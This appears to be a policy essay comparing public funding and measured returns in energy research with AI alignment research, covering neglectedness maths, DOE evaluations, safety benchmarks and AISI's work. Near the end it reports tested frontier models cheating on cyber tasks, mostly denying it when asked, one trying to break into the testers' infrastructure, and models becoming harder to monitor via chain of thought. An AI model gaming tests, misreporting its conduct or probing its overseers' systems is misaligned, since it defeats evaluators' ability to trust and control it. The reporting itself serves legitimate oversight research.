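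Dividing climate finance by public funding for alignment research gives a ratio of at least 18,000, mostly because the climate figure includes deployment and private money and the AI figure does not.

Adding AI deployment would make the totals much more alike, but deciding what to count would be hard. For energy efficiency, the IEA counts only the extra cost of a product more efficient than the local market average. If an efficient fridge costs $700 and an average one $600, the investment is $100. The same rule for AI would count the extra cost of a safer model over an ordinary one. But the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions makes it more useful as well as better aligned, and nobody sells the less safe version for comparison. Security spending has the same problem, since it protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public.

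The total would also grow with the AI industry. If people use a model twice as much, the company may spend twice as much on monitoring it without making anyone safer. A monitor that works on today's models might also be useless against a model capable enough to evade it. Someone who cares mainly about losing control of much more advanced systems would have reason to give most current deployment spending little weight.

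### Which resources belong in the formula?

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) distinguishes three meanings of "neglected." A cause can be neglected because more resources would lead to more promising work, because you care about it much more than the rest of society does, or because few people and dollars go to it now. A budget measures only current dollars. Using it to predict what more money would achieve requires an assumption, which in this debate is that the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/R, where R is the resources already going to the cause.

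For that purpose, R should include all the resources that reduce the problem. Each kind of spending needs a weight for how well it substitutes for the next dollar. If the next dollar would pay for research, this gives:

R = research + w × deployment

The weight w is 1 if a dollar spent on deployment reduces what the next dollar of research can achieve by as much as a dollar spent on research would, and 0 if deployment spending doesn't affect what further research can achieve.

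In a hypothetical example, field A spends 40 on research and 2,000 on deployment, while field B spends 1 on research and 4 on deployment. A's importance multiplied by its tractability (V × k) is 100 times B's.

| Weight on deployment | R in field A | R in field B | Funding ratio | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 40 | A, by a factor of 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 240 | 1.4 | 171 | B, by a factor of 1.7 |
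| 1 | 2,040 | 5 | 408 | B, by a factor of 4.1 |

A small weight on deployment is enough to reverse the answer, although nothing about the two fields has changed.

The reversal comes from changing R while keeping k fixed. Because k measures progress per proportional increase in R, it depends on which resources R includes. A 10% increase in field A is 4 more units if R counts only research, but 204 more if it also counts deployment in full, and 204 units should produce much more progress. To keep the value of the next dollar the same, k would have to be 51 times as high in A and 5 times as high in B. With those corrections, the next dollar is again worth 2.5 times as much in A as in B.

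80,000 Hours makes the same point in general terms, saying that a weighted measure should lead to roughly the same answer if the analyst uses it for both neglectedness and solvability. People rarely do this, because budgets are easy to look up and k is mostly guesswork. Instead, they usually assume that k is about the same in both fields. That assumption is much more plausible for two research fields than for a research field and a construction market, which is the best reason to prefer research budgets.

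The right weight for the real climate case is hard to determine. Installing solar panels teaches manufacturers how to make them more cheaply, which replaces some research and pushes the weight above 0. But a bigger market also makes each discovery more valuable, which could push the weight below 0. A weight near 1 seems implausible if the next dollar would fund research, but more reasonable if it would help pay for another solar farm.

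### What writers on cause prioritisation recommend

In *ITN 201*, Lizka describes the common error of using a broad version of a problem to estimate its importance but a narrow version to estimate its funding. In AI safety, this would mean crediting alignment research with the full value of preventing a catastrophe while ignoring spending on monitoring, security and regulation. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If that is right, someone who counts only alignment funding should count only the part of the risk that alignment research could remove. The same applies to energy research, because a better solar cell cuts no emissions until someone installs it.

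Broad definitions can also inflate a score without changing where the money goes. Lizka imagines a plan to vaccinate 100 people. An analyst redefines the problem to include another 100,000 hard-to-reach people in a war zone, which makes the problem seem about 1,000 times as important. If the analyst also relies on the rule of thumb that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100, the plan looks at least ten times better than before, although the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

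*There can be highly neglected solutions to less neglected* proposes looking at each solution separately. Climate change as a whole is well funded, but according to the essay only a few organisations work on protecting rainforests. This approach suits donors, who have to fund particular projects, and it means a narrow climate topic could be as neglected as alignment. But its importance must then be judged just as narrowly, by what protecting rainforests could achieve.

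Some writers doubt the value of comparing funding levels at all. *Everything is neglected* argues that knowing a field gets less money than it needs, or less than some other field, tells a donor little. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that low funding is a weaker sign of high impact when other funders share the donor's values. If those funders have looked carefully, they may have passed over a field because they found little worth funding.

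80,000 Hours accepts that neglect of a problem is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting it, but thinks such reasons are common because society undervalues future generations. Public spending on AI safety is probably low partly because the field is new and governments are slow, which would count as a bad reason.

### When 1/R gives the wrong answer

*Against neglectedness* argues that the framework doesn't apply to causes where work achieves little until all of it is in place. Cutting emissions isn't such a cause, since every tonne avoided reduces warming a little. AI safety might be, if blocking nine ways for a system to escape control doesn't help when it finds a tenth.

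A threshold distorts the formula's results less when nobody knows where it is. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit of working on a single problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources. Suppose a problem will take between 10 and 10,000 units to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range. Going from 10 to 20 units raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. But if the problem is known to need 1,000 units and the field has 10, one more unit on its own achieves nothing.

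Returns can also increase while a field is young. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), saulius argued that new causes have set-up costs because nobody has the basic knowledge, the first employees have no mentors, and donors have never heard of the problem. One commenter suggested judging neglectedness by the size of the investment on offer, because a small grant might be spent entirely on set-up costs, while a large one would exceed them.

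The effect is easy to see with an S-shaped curve, such as:

progress = R² ÷ (R² + 100²)

On this curve, the next unit is worth about ten times as much to a field with 10 units as to a field with 1, whereas 1/R predicts it would be worth a tenth as much. But as 1/R predicts, the next unit is worth 100 times as much to a field with 10 units as to one with 1,000. So the formula could be badly wrong about tiny fields and still be right about AI safety and climate.

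AI safety has probably passed the early stage, in which returns increase with scale. In an interview that saulius quotes, MacAskill said that returns follow an S-curve and that people in AI had already built the infrastructure they needed to have an impact. That was by 2020, when the field was far smaller. 80,000 Hours doubts that increasing returns last beyond a very small scale, except within individual organisations. A new national institute with a handful of staff could still have increasing returns.

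Donny Feng argues that returns can increase in crowded fields too. Solar power attracts huge sums but produces only about 7% of the world's electricity, and more investment encourages grids, storage and charging stations that make the next solar farm more useful. Feng is right that past spending can make later spending more effective. But rapid growth and falling costs show only that solar investment as a whole has paid off. A donor's next dollar might not do more than the last one, and private investors might have built the same solar farm anyway.

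Money may also be the wrong thing to count. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* includes the point that a field with plenty of money and few skilled people should be described as short of people, not as "somewhat neglected". Suppose every project needs $1 million and one experienced supervisor, and a field has $50 million and 50 supervisors. Doubling the money pays for no extra projects until there are more supervisors, and in the meantime it may just raise salaries. Over ten years the money could pay for enough training to end the shortage, but that would help little if dangerous systems arrive in three.

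The choice of unit matters in the 80,000 Hours scoring system, which treats $1 billion a year as equivalent to 10,000 full-time staff. Todd's upper estimate for AI safety is about $1 billion, but the field has about 1,100 researchers, so it looks roughly ten times as neglected by headcount as by money. When the two measures disagree, the system uses the one that makes the field look less neglected, which here is money. Part of the difference arises because the conversion implies $100,000 a person, and AI safety researchers cost much more once their computing is included.

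MacAskill thought work on climate change could also take on far more people than work on AI risk, which needed specialised skills.

Researchers can use a grant to rent chips within days, but they can't use it to buy access to a company's unreleased model. Computing power can also be scarce, even inside an AI company. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly struggled to get the computing power the company had promised it.

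### Choosing a basis

Most disagreements about the right total are really disagreements about the question.

| Question | Best basis |
|---|---|
| How much priority do governments give to new knowledge in each field? | Public research budgets |
| How much would another research dollar achieve? | Public, company and philanthropic research, plus deployment at a low weight |
| How much would another deployment dollar achieve? | Money for that kind of deployment, including what investors will spend anyway |
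| How much is the world doing about each problem? | Total flows, with monitoring, safeguards, security and compliance on the AI side |
| Where is another researcher most useful? | The number of people with the relevant skills, and the money and computing available to them |

The argument that AI safety is neglected is usually about the question of how much good an additional dollar of research would do. The answer depends partly on total research spending, and public budgets are a rather poor proxy for that total while company spending on AI safety remains unknown. Comparing total climate finance with AI research funding doesn't help answer the question.

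## What has public energy research achieved for its cost?

Most evidence on the returns on public energy research comes from the United States. According to the IEA, the most fully evaluated American programmes usually brought benefits worth at least three times their cost. But returns varied enormously, and a few technologies produced most of the gains. No comparable evaluation exists for the $55 billion a year that governments worldwide spend on energy research.

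### How a retrospective evaluation works

A retrospective evaluation compares what happened after a programme with the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. If research made a product cheaper, the evaluator takes four steps:

1. Collect the product's actual cost in each year.
2. Estimate what it would have cost in each year without the programme.
3. Multiply the difference by the number of units sold, and add up the savings.
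4. Divide the savings by what the programme cost.

The result is the benefit-to-cost ratio. The second step is the hardest, since nobody can observe the world without the programme.

Evaluators usually also discount later benefits, because money received today could earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of r, a benefit of B dollars in t years has a present value of:

B ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose a government spends $100 million now on heat pump research. To keep the sums short, assume that people buy heat pumps in only three later years:

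| Year | Cost without the programme | Actual cost | Units sold | Total saving | Present value at 3% | Present value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $900 | 0.5 million | $50 million | $37 million | $25 million |
| 20 | $900 | $700 | 1 million | $200 million | $111 million | $52 million |
| 30 | $800 | $500 | 1.5 million | $450 million | $185 million | $59 million |
| Total | | | | $700 million | $333 million | $136 million |

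The benefit-to-cost ratio is 7 without discounting, 3.3 at a 3% discount rate and 1.4 at 7%. Benefits equal costs at a discount rate of about 8.5%, which is called the internal rate of return.

The ratios depend just as much on what would have happened without the programme. If half of each cost reduction would have happened anyway, perhaps because of research abroad, all three ratios halve, and at 7% the programme returns only 70 cents per dollar.

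### Seven American evaluations

Since 2010 the US Department of Energy's efficiency and renewables office has commissioned seven studies of this kind. They share a method, which Ruegg, O'Connor and Loomis (2014), in *Evaluating Realized Impacts of DOE/EERE R&D Programs*, set out as the office's standard. Dowd (2025), in *Summary of Seven Economic Return-on-Investment Impact Evaluation Studies*, gives the costs and benefits from which the undiscounted ratios below were calculated, as well as the discounted ratios:

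| Research evaluated | Undiscounted | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, cooling and appliances | 299 | 164 | 74 |
| Geothermal, four technologies | 275 | 197 | 126 |
| Diesel and other combustion engines | 75 | 66 | 53 |
| Wind | 39 | 18 | 6 |
| Home insulation and airtightness | 9 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Solar panels | 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Batteries for hybrid and electric cars | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2 |

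The IEA's ratios are undiscounted, so they show the returns at their highest. The IEA says that wind and geothermal research returned several hundred dollars per dollar spent. The geothermal figure in the table is consistent with that, but the wind figure is 39.

The IEA quotes annual rates of return of 15.4% for wind, 17% for solar and 22% for geothermal. Solar has a higher rate of return than wind but a much lower benefit-to-cost ratio. This is because a rate of return gives most weight to early benefits, while a ratio calculated with a low discount rate also reflects large benefits that arrive decades later.

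### What solar research saved

O'Connor, Loomis and Braun (2010) evaluated $3.7 billion (in 2008 prices) of Department of Energy solar research from 1975 to 2008 in *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Evaluation of DOE Investment in Photovoltaic Energy Systems*. They interviewed people at solar companies, academics and government scientists about how the technology would have developed without the department's money and expertise. American companies produced panels for about $84 per watt in 1975 and $1.92 per watt in 2008. From the interviews, they estimated that the 2008 cost would have been $5.27 per watt without the department's support.

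That difference and longer-lasting panels account for nearly all of the $18.7 billion in benefits. Of that, $11.3 billion came from panels installed in the United States and $6.8 billion from cheaper production of panels for other countries. Better methods of refining silicon added $630 million.

A single early programme, the Flat-Plate Solar Array Project, produced 84% of the benefits and cost $535 million, or 14% of the total. From 1975 to 1985 it worked on silicon refining, automated assembly and panel durability. The evaluators estimated that without the project, the industry would have needed 22 years to make the progress it made in those ten.

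Later programmes for manufacturing and thin-film panels cost $495 million and produced the rest of the estimated benefits. The remaining $2.7 billion paid for work whose benefits nobody estimated. O'Connor and colleagues still included the cost of that work, so in this respect their benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.8 to 5 is probably too low.

### Why geothermal looks so good

The geothermal benefit-cost ratios of 126 to 275 cover only four successful technologies in the research programme. The evaluation published by the U.S. Department of Energy (2015) chose four technologies that had brought significant benefits and had used only 3.8% of the programme's budget. At a 7% discount rate, the benefits were 126 times their cost but only 4.9 times the cost of the whole programme. The 22% rate of return is also for the whole programme. Dowd's summary describes the evaluation as covering the entire geothermal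 office but counts only the cost of the four technologies, so the programme's ratio at 7% appears to be about 26 times its actual value.

Most of the benefits came from the oil and gas industry. A type of diamond-tipped drill bit produced 96.7% of them, because it needs replacing less often, which reduces the cost of hiring drilling rigs. Geothermal developers need such bits for hard rock, but oil and gas companies became the main users. In 2006, they used these bits to drill about 60% of the total length of their wells worldwide.

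The three technologies other than the drill bits had measured benefits, including the health benefits of cleaner air, worth less than a quarter of the programme's cost. One of them, a heat-resistant cement, had returned 50 cents per dollar at a 7% discount rate. The evaluation covered benefits only up to 2008, when few companies had adopted the cement.

The drill bits were an economic success, but their benefit to the climate is doubtful because cheaper drilling makes it profitable to extract more oil and gas. A high benefit-to-cost ratio for energy research therefore does not measure progress on climate change.

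The ratios also leave out most of any climate benefit. *Evaluating the economic return to public wind energy research and development* (Wiser and Millstein, 2020) estimated that 1,510 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions were avoided but put no price on them. At an illustrative price of $50 a tonne, they would add about $75 billion to undiscounted benefits of $117 billion.

### Three programmes out of 39

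The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) found a still more uneven pattern. The Council, which advised the US government on science, reviewed the Department of Energy's research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels from 1978 to 2000, looking closely at 17 efficiency programmes and 22 fossil fuel programmes. Together, these programmes cost $13 billion and returned about $40 billion, according to Grist's *Get rich quick*.

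Nearly three-quarters of the return came from three efficiency programmes that cost about $11 million in total. They improved refrigerator compressors, the electronics in fluorescent lights, and heat-resistant coatings for windows, and returned more than $2,500 per dollar spent. The other 36 programmes cost almost $13 billion and returned a little over $10 billion, or about 80 cents per dollar.

Physics Today's *Energy Research Report* (2001) puts the cost higher, at $22.3 billion, apparently because it includes all the department's spending on these two kinds of research. If the programmes without a detailed review achieved nothing, the overall ratio of benefits to cost falls from about 3 to 1.8.

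Government standards later required the efficiency that the three winning technologies had made possible, so manufacturers across the country adopted the technologies. According to an account by International Information Programs, a US government information service, the Council said this had "dramatically" compounded their impact. The standards therefore deserve some of the credit for the benefit, along with the $11 million of research. But the standards might have been weaker or later without the research, so the benefit can't be cleanly divided between them.

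The technical work in the refrigerator programme was modest. A series of low-cost changes made compressors 50% more efficient between 1980 and 1989, according to the National Academies case study. The changes cost manufacturers an estimated $3 to $8 per compressor. The reviewers' estimate of the savings started from a spreadsheet supplied by the department. This is a weakness, although few other organisations would have had the data.

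The department could not have known in 1978 which three would be the winners, so some of its other spending was needed to find them. The Council also gave credit for knowledge and for technologies that might become useful if energy prices or regulations changed. This is reasonable, since such technologies can be worth funding even if they are never needed, but it makes it hard to count any programme as a failure.

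The projected benefits of future research also depend on policy. Resources for the Future's *The Value of Advanced Energy Funding* asked experts how far additional research funding would lower the costs of several technologies, and they expected reductions of 9% to 30% by 2035. Projected benefits were 6.9 times costs without a national clean electricity standard and 10.5 times with one.

### Evidence that doesn't rely on interviews

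Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used a much stronger design to study the Department of Energy's grants to small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. Companies just above and just below it were similar, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant.

A first-stage grant of $150,000 increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. Young companies with little money of their own benefited most. Howell concluded that the grants helped because companies used them to build prototypes, which reduced investors' uncertainty about the technology. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had much less effect.

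Howell's results are good evidence that small, early grants changed what companies did. They don't give a benefit-to-cost ratio for society, because a company can raise money and sell products without saving much energy. Without the grants, some of the venture capital might also have gone to rival companies.

ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk research, mostly reports outputs. According to the IEA, it has given $4.2 billion to more than 1,700 projects since 2009. The projects led to 173 new companies, and 36 companies have been bought or listed on a stock exchange, at a combined value of more than $22.3 billion. That value is about five times ARPA-E's funding, but the ratio doesn't measure the return on public money, because the valuations also reflect private investors' money and some of the companies would have succeeded without ARPA-E.

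Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with similar companies. The funded start-ups patented more than every comparison group. They also did better in business than applicants ARPA-E had rejected, but no better than other clean technology start-ups. The study included only 25 funded companies, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and it followed them for less than a decade, which is a short time in the energy industry.

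Most causal studies look at a single programme. Dugoua (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, looks across the US Department of Energy's research, using unexpected changes in funding to estimate what it has achieved in each technology and year. This should help separate the effect of the money from the effects of energy prices and other policies, which often change at the same time.

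### Did research or bigger factories make solar cheap?

Solar panels became cheaper partly because companies built larger factories and gained experience, so public research did not cause the whole fall in cost. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimated how much different causes contributed to the fall of about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They modeled how factors such as the amount of silicon and the size of the factory affect a panel's cost, calculated how much each change had saved, and then assigned each change to a cause.

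Research accounted for around 60% of the decline, larger scale for about a fifth, and manufacturing experience for less than a tenth. After 2001, scale became almost as important as research.

The 60% includes research by companies, so it is an upper limit for the direct contribution of public research. Companies did much of their research because subsidies had created a market for panels. Kavlak and colleagues therefore also credit policies that expanded the market with about 60% of the decline. The two figures overlap, so they can't be added.

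This makes the interview-based estimate for American research harder to interpret. O'Connor and colleagues knew that larger production also cuts costs, and they asked companies what would have changed without the department. But even a well-informed executive would find it hard to say how large the factories would have been if the industry had had different costs and customers.

### Programmes that failed

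The most expensive failures came from building large plants before there was a dependable market for their output. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government supported synthetic fuels, which are oil and gas substitutes made mostly from coal and shale. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 with about $20 billion in initial funding and a goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, and the corporation closed in 1986, far short of the goal and with most of the money unspent.

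One large plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, did get built with a separate federal loan guarantee. It turns coal into gas, cost about $2 billion and opened in 1984. A year later, its owners defaulted on roughly $1.5 billion of debt. The government took over the plant and sold it in 1988 for $85 million and a share of future profits. The plant continued to make gas for decades, so the technology worked, but the energy price forecasts used to plan it were badly wrong. The IEA's figures for research budgets leave out loan guarantees, so they wouldn't include a loss like this.

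Carbon capture has a similar record. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined eight demonstration projects at coal plants that had received $684 million from the Department of Energy since 2009. Only one, Petra Nova in Texas, began operating. It shut in 2020, when low oil prices reduced the value of the carbon dioxide it sold to an oil field, and restarted in 2023. The department had spent $472 million on four projects that were never built, nearly $300 million more than it had planned for their design stages. The auditors found that senior officials had told staff to bypass controls meant to limit such losses. Three projects at industrial sites received $438 million, and two of them went into operation.

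Some programmes end before anyone can tell whether they would have worked. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory finished its $372 million Mirror Fusion Test Facility in 1986, and the government shut it down for budget reasons before it had run any experiments. The government had already paid nearly all the cost, so closing the facility saved little money and gave up the results those experiments would have produced.

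None of these projects appears in the seven evaluations of efficiency and renewables research. Including them would hardly change the total, because the benefits in those studies come to $638 billion in 2024 prices. But the failures are a reason not to apply an average benefit-to-cost ratio to demonstration plants, where one bad decision can cost more than the entire Flat-Plate Solar Array Project.

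### How reliable are the ratios?

Estimates of what would have happened without the department's research depend heavily on judgement. The wind study assumed that progress would have come six years later without it and credited the department with 80% of the benefit. The battery study also assumed a six-year delay, based on a survey of 54 experts. The engine study credited the department with all of the benefit, because companies would have found the research too expensive and hard to coordinate. The department's share for the drill bits was 50%.

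The ratio changes in proportion to these shares. If the department deserved 40% of the credit for wind, the ratio at a 3% discount rate would be 9 instead of 18. Wiser and Millstein tried several other methods and assumptions and got ratios between 7 and 21, so the benefits of wind research exceeded its cost in all of them. The solar result at a 7% discount rate is much less secure, since the ratio would fall below one if the true benefits were half as large.

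Interviewees may also be biased. Many of those in the solar study worked at companies that had received the department's money, and they had little reason to say it made no difference. But they were also among the people who knew the industry best.

The selection of programmes is a more obvious problem. Dowd explains that the office chose research that seemed to have had measurable successes and had enough data. A presentation by Jordan, who managed the early studies at Sandia National Laboratories, lists the studies' first objective as showing investors that the programmes are "Worth It". Outside evaluators did the work and other experts reviewed it, but an office trying to prove its value had a reason to leave out its worst programmes.

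The seven studies cover about $14 billion of the $59 billion the office spent between 1976 and 2017. Even if the other $45 billion achieved nothing, the $638 billion in measured benefits would be about 11 times the office's total spending, before discounting. Studying mainly successful programs therefore can't explain the overall result, although wrong assumptions about what would have happened without the research could. Nearly half of the benefits come from the single study of heating, cooling and appliances, so an error there would affect the total more than errors in all the solar, battery and insulation work combined.

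The IEA applies a benefit-cost ratio of 4 to the whole world. It assumes that governments will spend as much over the next decade as the $450 billion they spent over the last, and calculates a net return of $180 billion a year. But $180 billion is the annual return over 20 years on $900 billion of spending before subtracting the cost, so the net return would be $135 billion a year. The ratio is also a guess for China and Europe, whose programmes haven't had evaluations of this kind.

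Using models of the whole economy, the EU has estimated that its general research programmes add €4 to €13 to GDP for each euro spent. The American studies measured savings rather than GDP, and energy is only part of what the EU programmes fund.

### Knowledge crosses borders

A country's research can benefit the rest of the world more than the country that paid for it. The British government funded the first lithium-ion battery patent in 1981, but Asian companies built most of the industry. An evaluation that counts only domestic benefits would miss nearly all that research's value. The American solar study counted savings on exported panels, but not what foreign manufacturers learned from American research.

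The same effect can also exaggerate a country's contribution. Japan started a large solar programme after the 1973 oil crisis, and American companies would have learned from it whatever their own government did. If every country credited itself with the same fall in solar costs, the national benefits would add up to more than the world received. Given how much China contributed, the IEA finds no reliable way to tell whether solar costs would have been any different if its members had spent nothing on the technology since 2015.

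For a global problem like climate change, the benefits to the whole world are what matter. National ratios therefore understate what all public research achieves together, and may overstate what one government's extra dollar adds.

### Results can take decades

The date of an evaluation can determine whether research looks worth its cost. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that American solar research had avoided about 1.1 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions by 2008. Judged on that alone, the $3.7 billion programme had cost about $3,500 per ton, which is a very high price. Most of the world's solar panels were installed after 2008, so the same research would look far better today. The battery study has the same problem, because it counted benefits only from cars sold by 2012, just before electric cars became common.

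Waiting longer to evaluate research makes its effects harder to trace, because companies close, people forget what happened, and later research increasingly contributes to the same product. The IEA recommends that governments start collecting data when a programme begins.

Public energy research can take decades to lead to a commercial industry, so an early evaluation can understate its value. Governments began field tests of next-generation geothermal energy, which extracts heat from rock without natural reservoirs of steam or hot water, in the early 1970s. Developers first raised money for a commercial-scale project in 2023, after oil and gas companies had improved horizontal drilling and fracturing for other reasons.

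## Does public money buy comparable progress in AI alignment?

Nobody can yet say whether a dollar of public money buys as much progress in alignment as in energy. Evaluators of solar research could start from the price of a panel, which fell from $84 to $1.92 per watt in 33 years, but alignment has no comparable unit for measuring progress. Public money has paid for tools and tests that companies and other governments use, but nobody has shown how much they reduce the risk from advanced AI.

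### What could stand in for cost per watt?

Good behaviour by an AI system is much harder to measure than power output, which is easy to count in watts and has a value buyers agree on. This is because the most important AI failures would happen in situations nobody has tested, perhaps in systems nobody has built.

Papers are the easiest output to count but probably the least informative. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants led to three papers, its £27 million would have bought 180 papers at £150,000 each. It would still be unclear whether the money was well spent, because a proof that rules out a whole approach and a minor variation on a known method each count as one paper.

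Adoption by companies is better evidence, because a company has to spend time and money to change its product. But companies mostly adopt what helps them now, so a method designed for much more capable systems could be extremely valuable and still go unused for years.

Flaws that testers find before release come closer to a real benefit. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers fixed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the count depends on how hard the testers look as well as on how many flaws exist. If they find 30 flaws in one model and 10 in the next, the second model may be safer, or the testers may have had less time with it. Finding a flaw is also worth little if the company would have found it a week later anyway.

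Expert judgement is the only direct way to estimate the reduction in risk. In a survey by Grace and others of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Because wording alone can double the estimate, such a survey can't detect whether a programme has lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

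Experts may do better with narrower questions. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with people at AI developers, governments, charities and universities to assess how people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to change. Within seven months, AISI had begun checking that forecast against its own tests.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

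Benchmark scores look most like a cost curve, because researchers can track the same test for years. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. They took three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
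2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best separates the models. It captured about 71% of the variation between them.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high is hard to tell apart from another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In this selection from their results, a higher score always means a safer model:

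| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising systems more capable than people | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
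| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked model capability. A company can raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to. More capable models tended to do worse on the last three benchmarks in the table, so a better score on those would be more convincing evidence of safety work.

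Small differences in how a measure is defined can greatly change the result. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain, and researchers would like AI models' confidence to match their accuracy in the same way. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula combines accuracy and calibration. A measure that isolates calibration error has a correlation of 20%. A funder who judged grants by Brier scores across different models would mostly be rewarding accuracy.

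A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Researchers can compare one model's scores with and without a new method, which holds capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues accept this but argue that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. The correlation could also arise because the companies with the most capable models do the most safety work. In that case, the capability and safety rankings would match even if the benchmark measured safety well.

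Those models are more than two years old, but later work has found a similar conflict between capability and safety. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Models that were better at predicting text could do more reasoning without writing it down. Some kinds of further training also made models better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they improve.

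Another, newer problem with test scores is that models can cheat. The AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber security tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them did not admit it when asked. One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

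The most practical warning for governments in *Safetywashing* is that grant applicants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work if the funder pays for safety. A programme could then meet every target for papers and benchmark scores while making AI more powerful but no safer.

### What has the public money produced?

AISI's clearest success is Inspect, a free toolkit for testing AI models. The institute released it in May 2024 and added a guide to its testing methods in June 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*). Several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, including some in the United States (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). These experts could have built their own tools, so their choice of Inspect is good evidence that it saves them work. But Inspect only measures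 models, so it improves safety only if someone acts on the results.

By spring 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). It had received roughly $220 million by then, or about $7 million per model. This is an upper limit, since the money also paid for research, grants and the institute's other work.

The closest equivalent to a cost curve in AI alignment is the time an expert needs to defeat a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The time testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, or about 40-fold, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

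That is a large improvement in a short time, measured in a sensible unit, hours of expert work. But comparing two models doesn't establish a trend, and the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The companies built those safeguards, and AISI helped test them. Nobody has estimated how strong the safeguards would have been without AISI, so the return on its funding can't be calculated.

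*Science* published UK AISI's research on how AI models persuade people. Another AISI study found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap matters for policy because safeguards on a closed model limit access to its abilities only until an open model can do the same things. Nine AISI staff also worked in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

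The Alignment Project is too young to judge. The UK government announced the project's first grants on February 20, 2026, so the oldest funded work has been running for less than ten months.

Britain's official performance measures would not show whether AISI's work had succeeded, even if it had prevented a catastrophe. DSIT places that work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the percentage of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That figure rose from 63% in 2022 to 66% in 2025.

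The institute's most important recent result comes from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Days earlier, AISI had said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

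This finding suggests that, for monitoring at least, solutions have recently not kept up with the growing difficulty of the problem. It is not evidence that AISI wasted its money, because measuring the problem accurately is a success, just as an accurate record of rising temperatures is a success for climate science.

### What governs the returns in each field?

Energy research can take 40 years to produce results and still be worthwhile, because the world will still need energy. Alignment research has to produce results before dangerous systems arrive, and nobody knows when that will be. If a project needs five years and there is an even chance that dangerous systems arrive sooner, its expected value halves, even before accounting for the chance that the research fails. Testing is less exposed to this risk than the longer-term grants for complexity theory, because a company can fix a newly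 discovered flaw within weeks.

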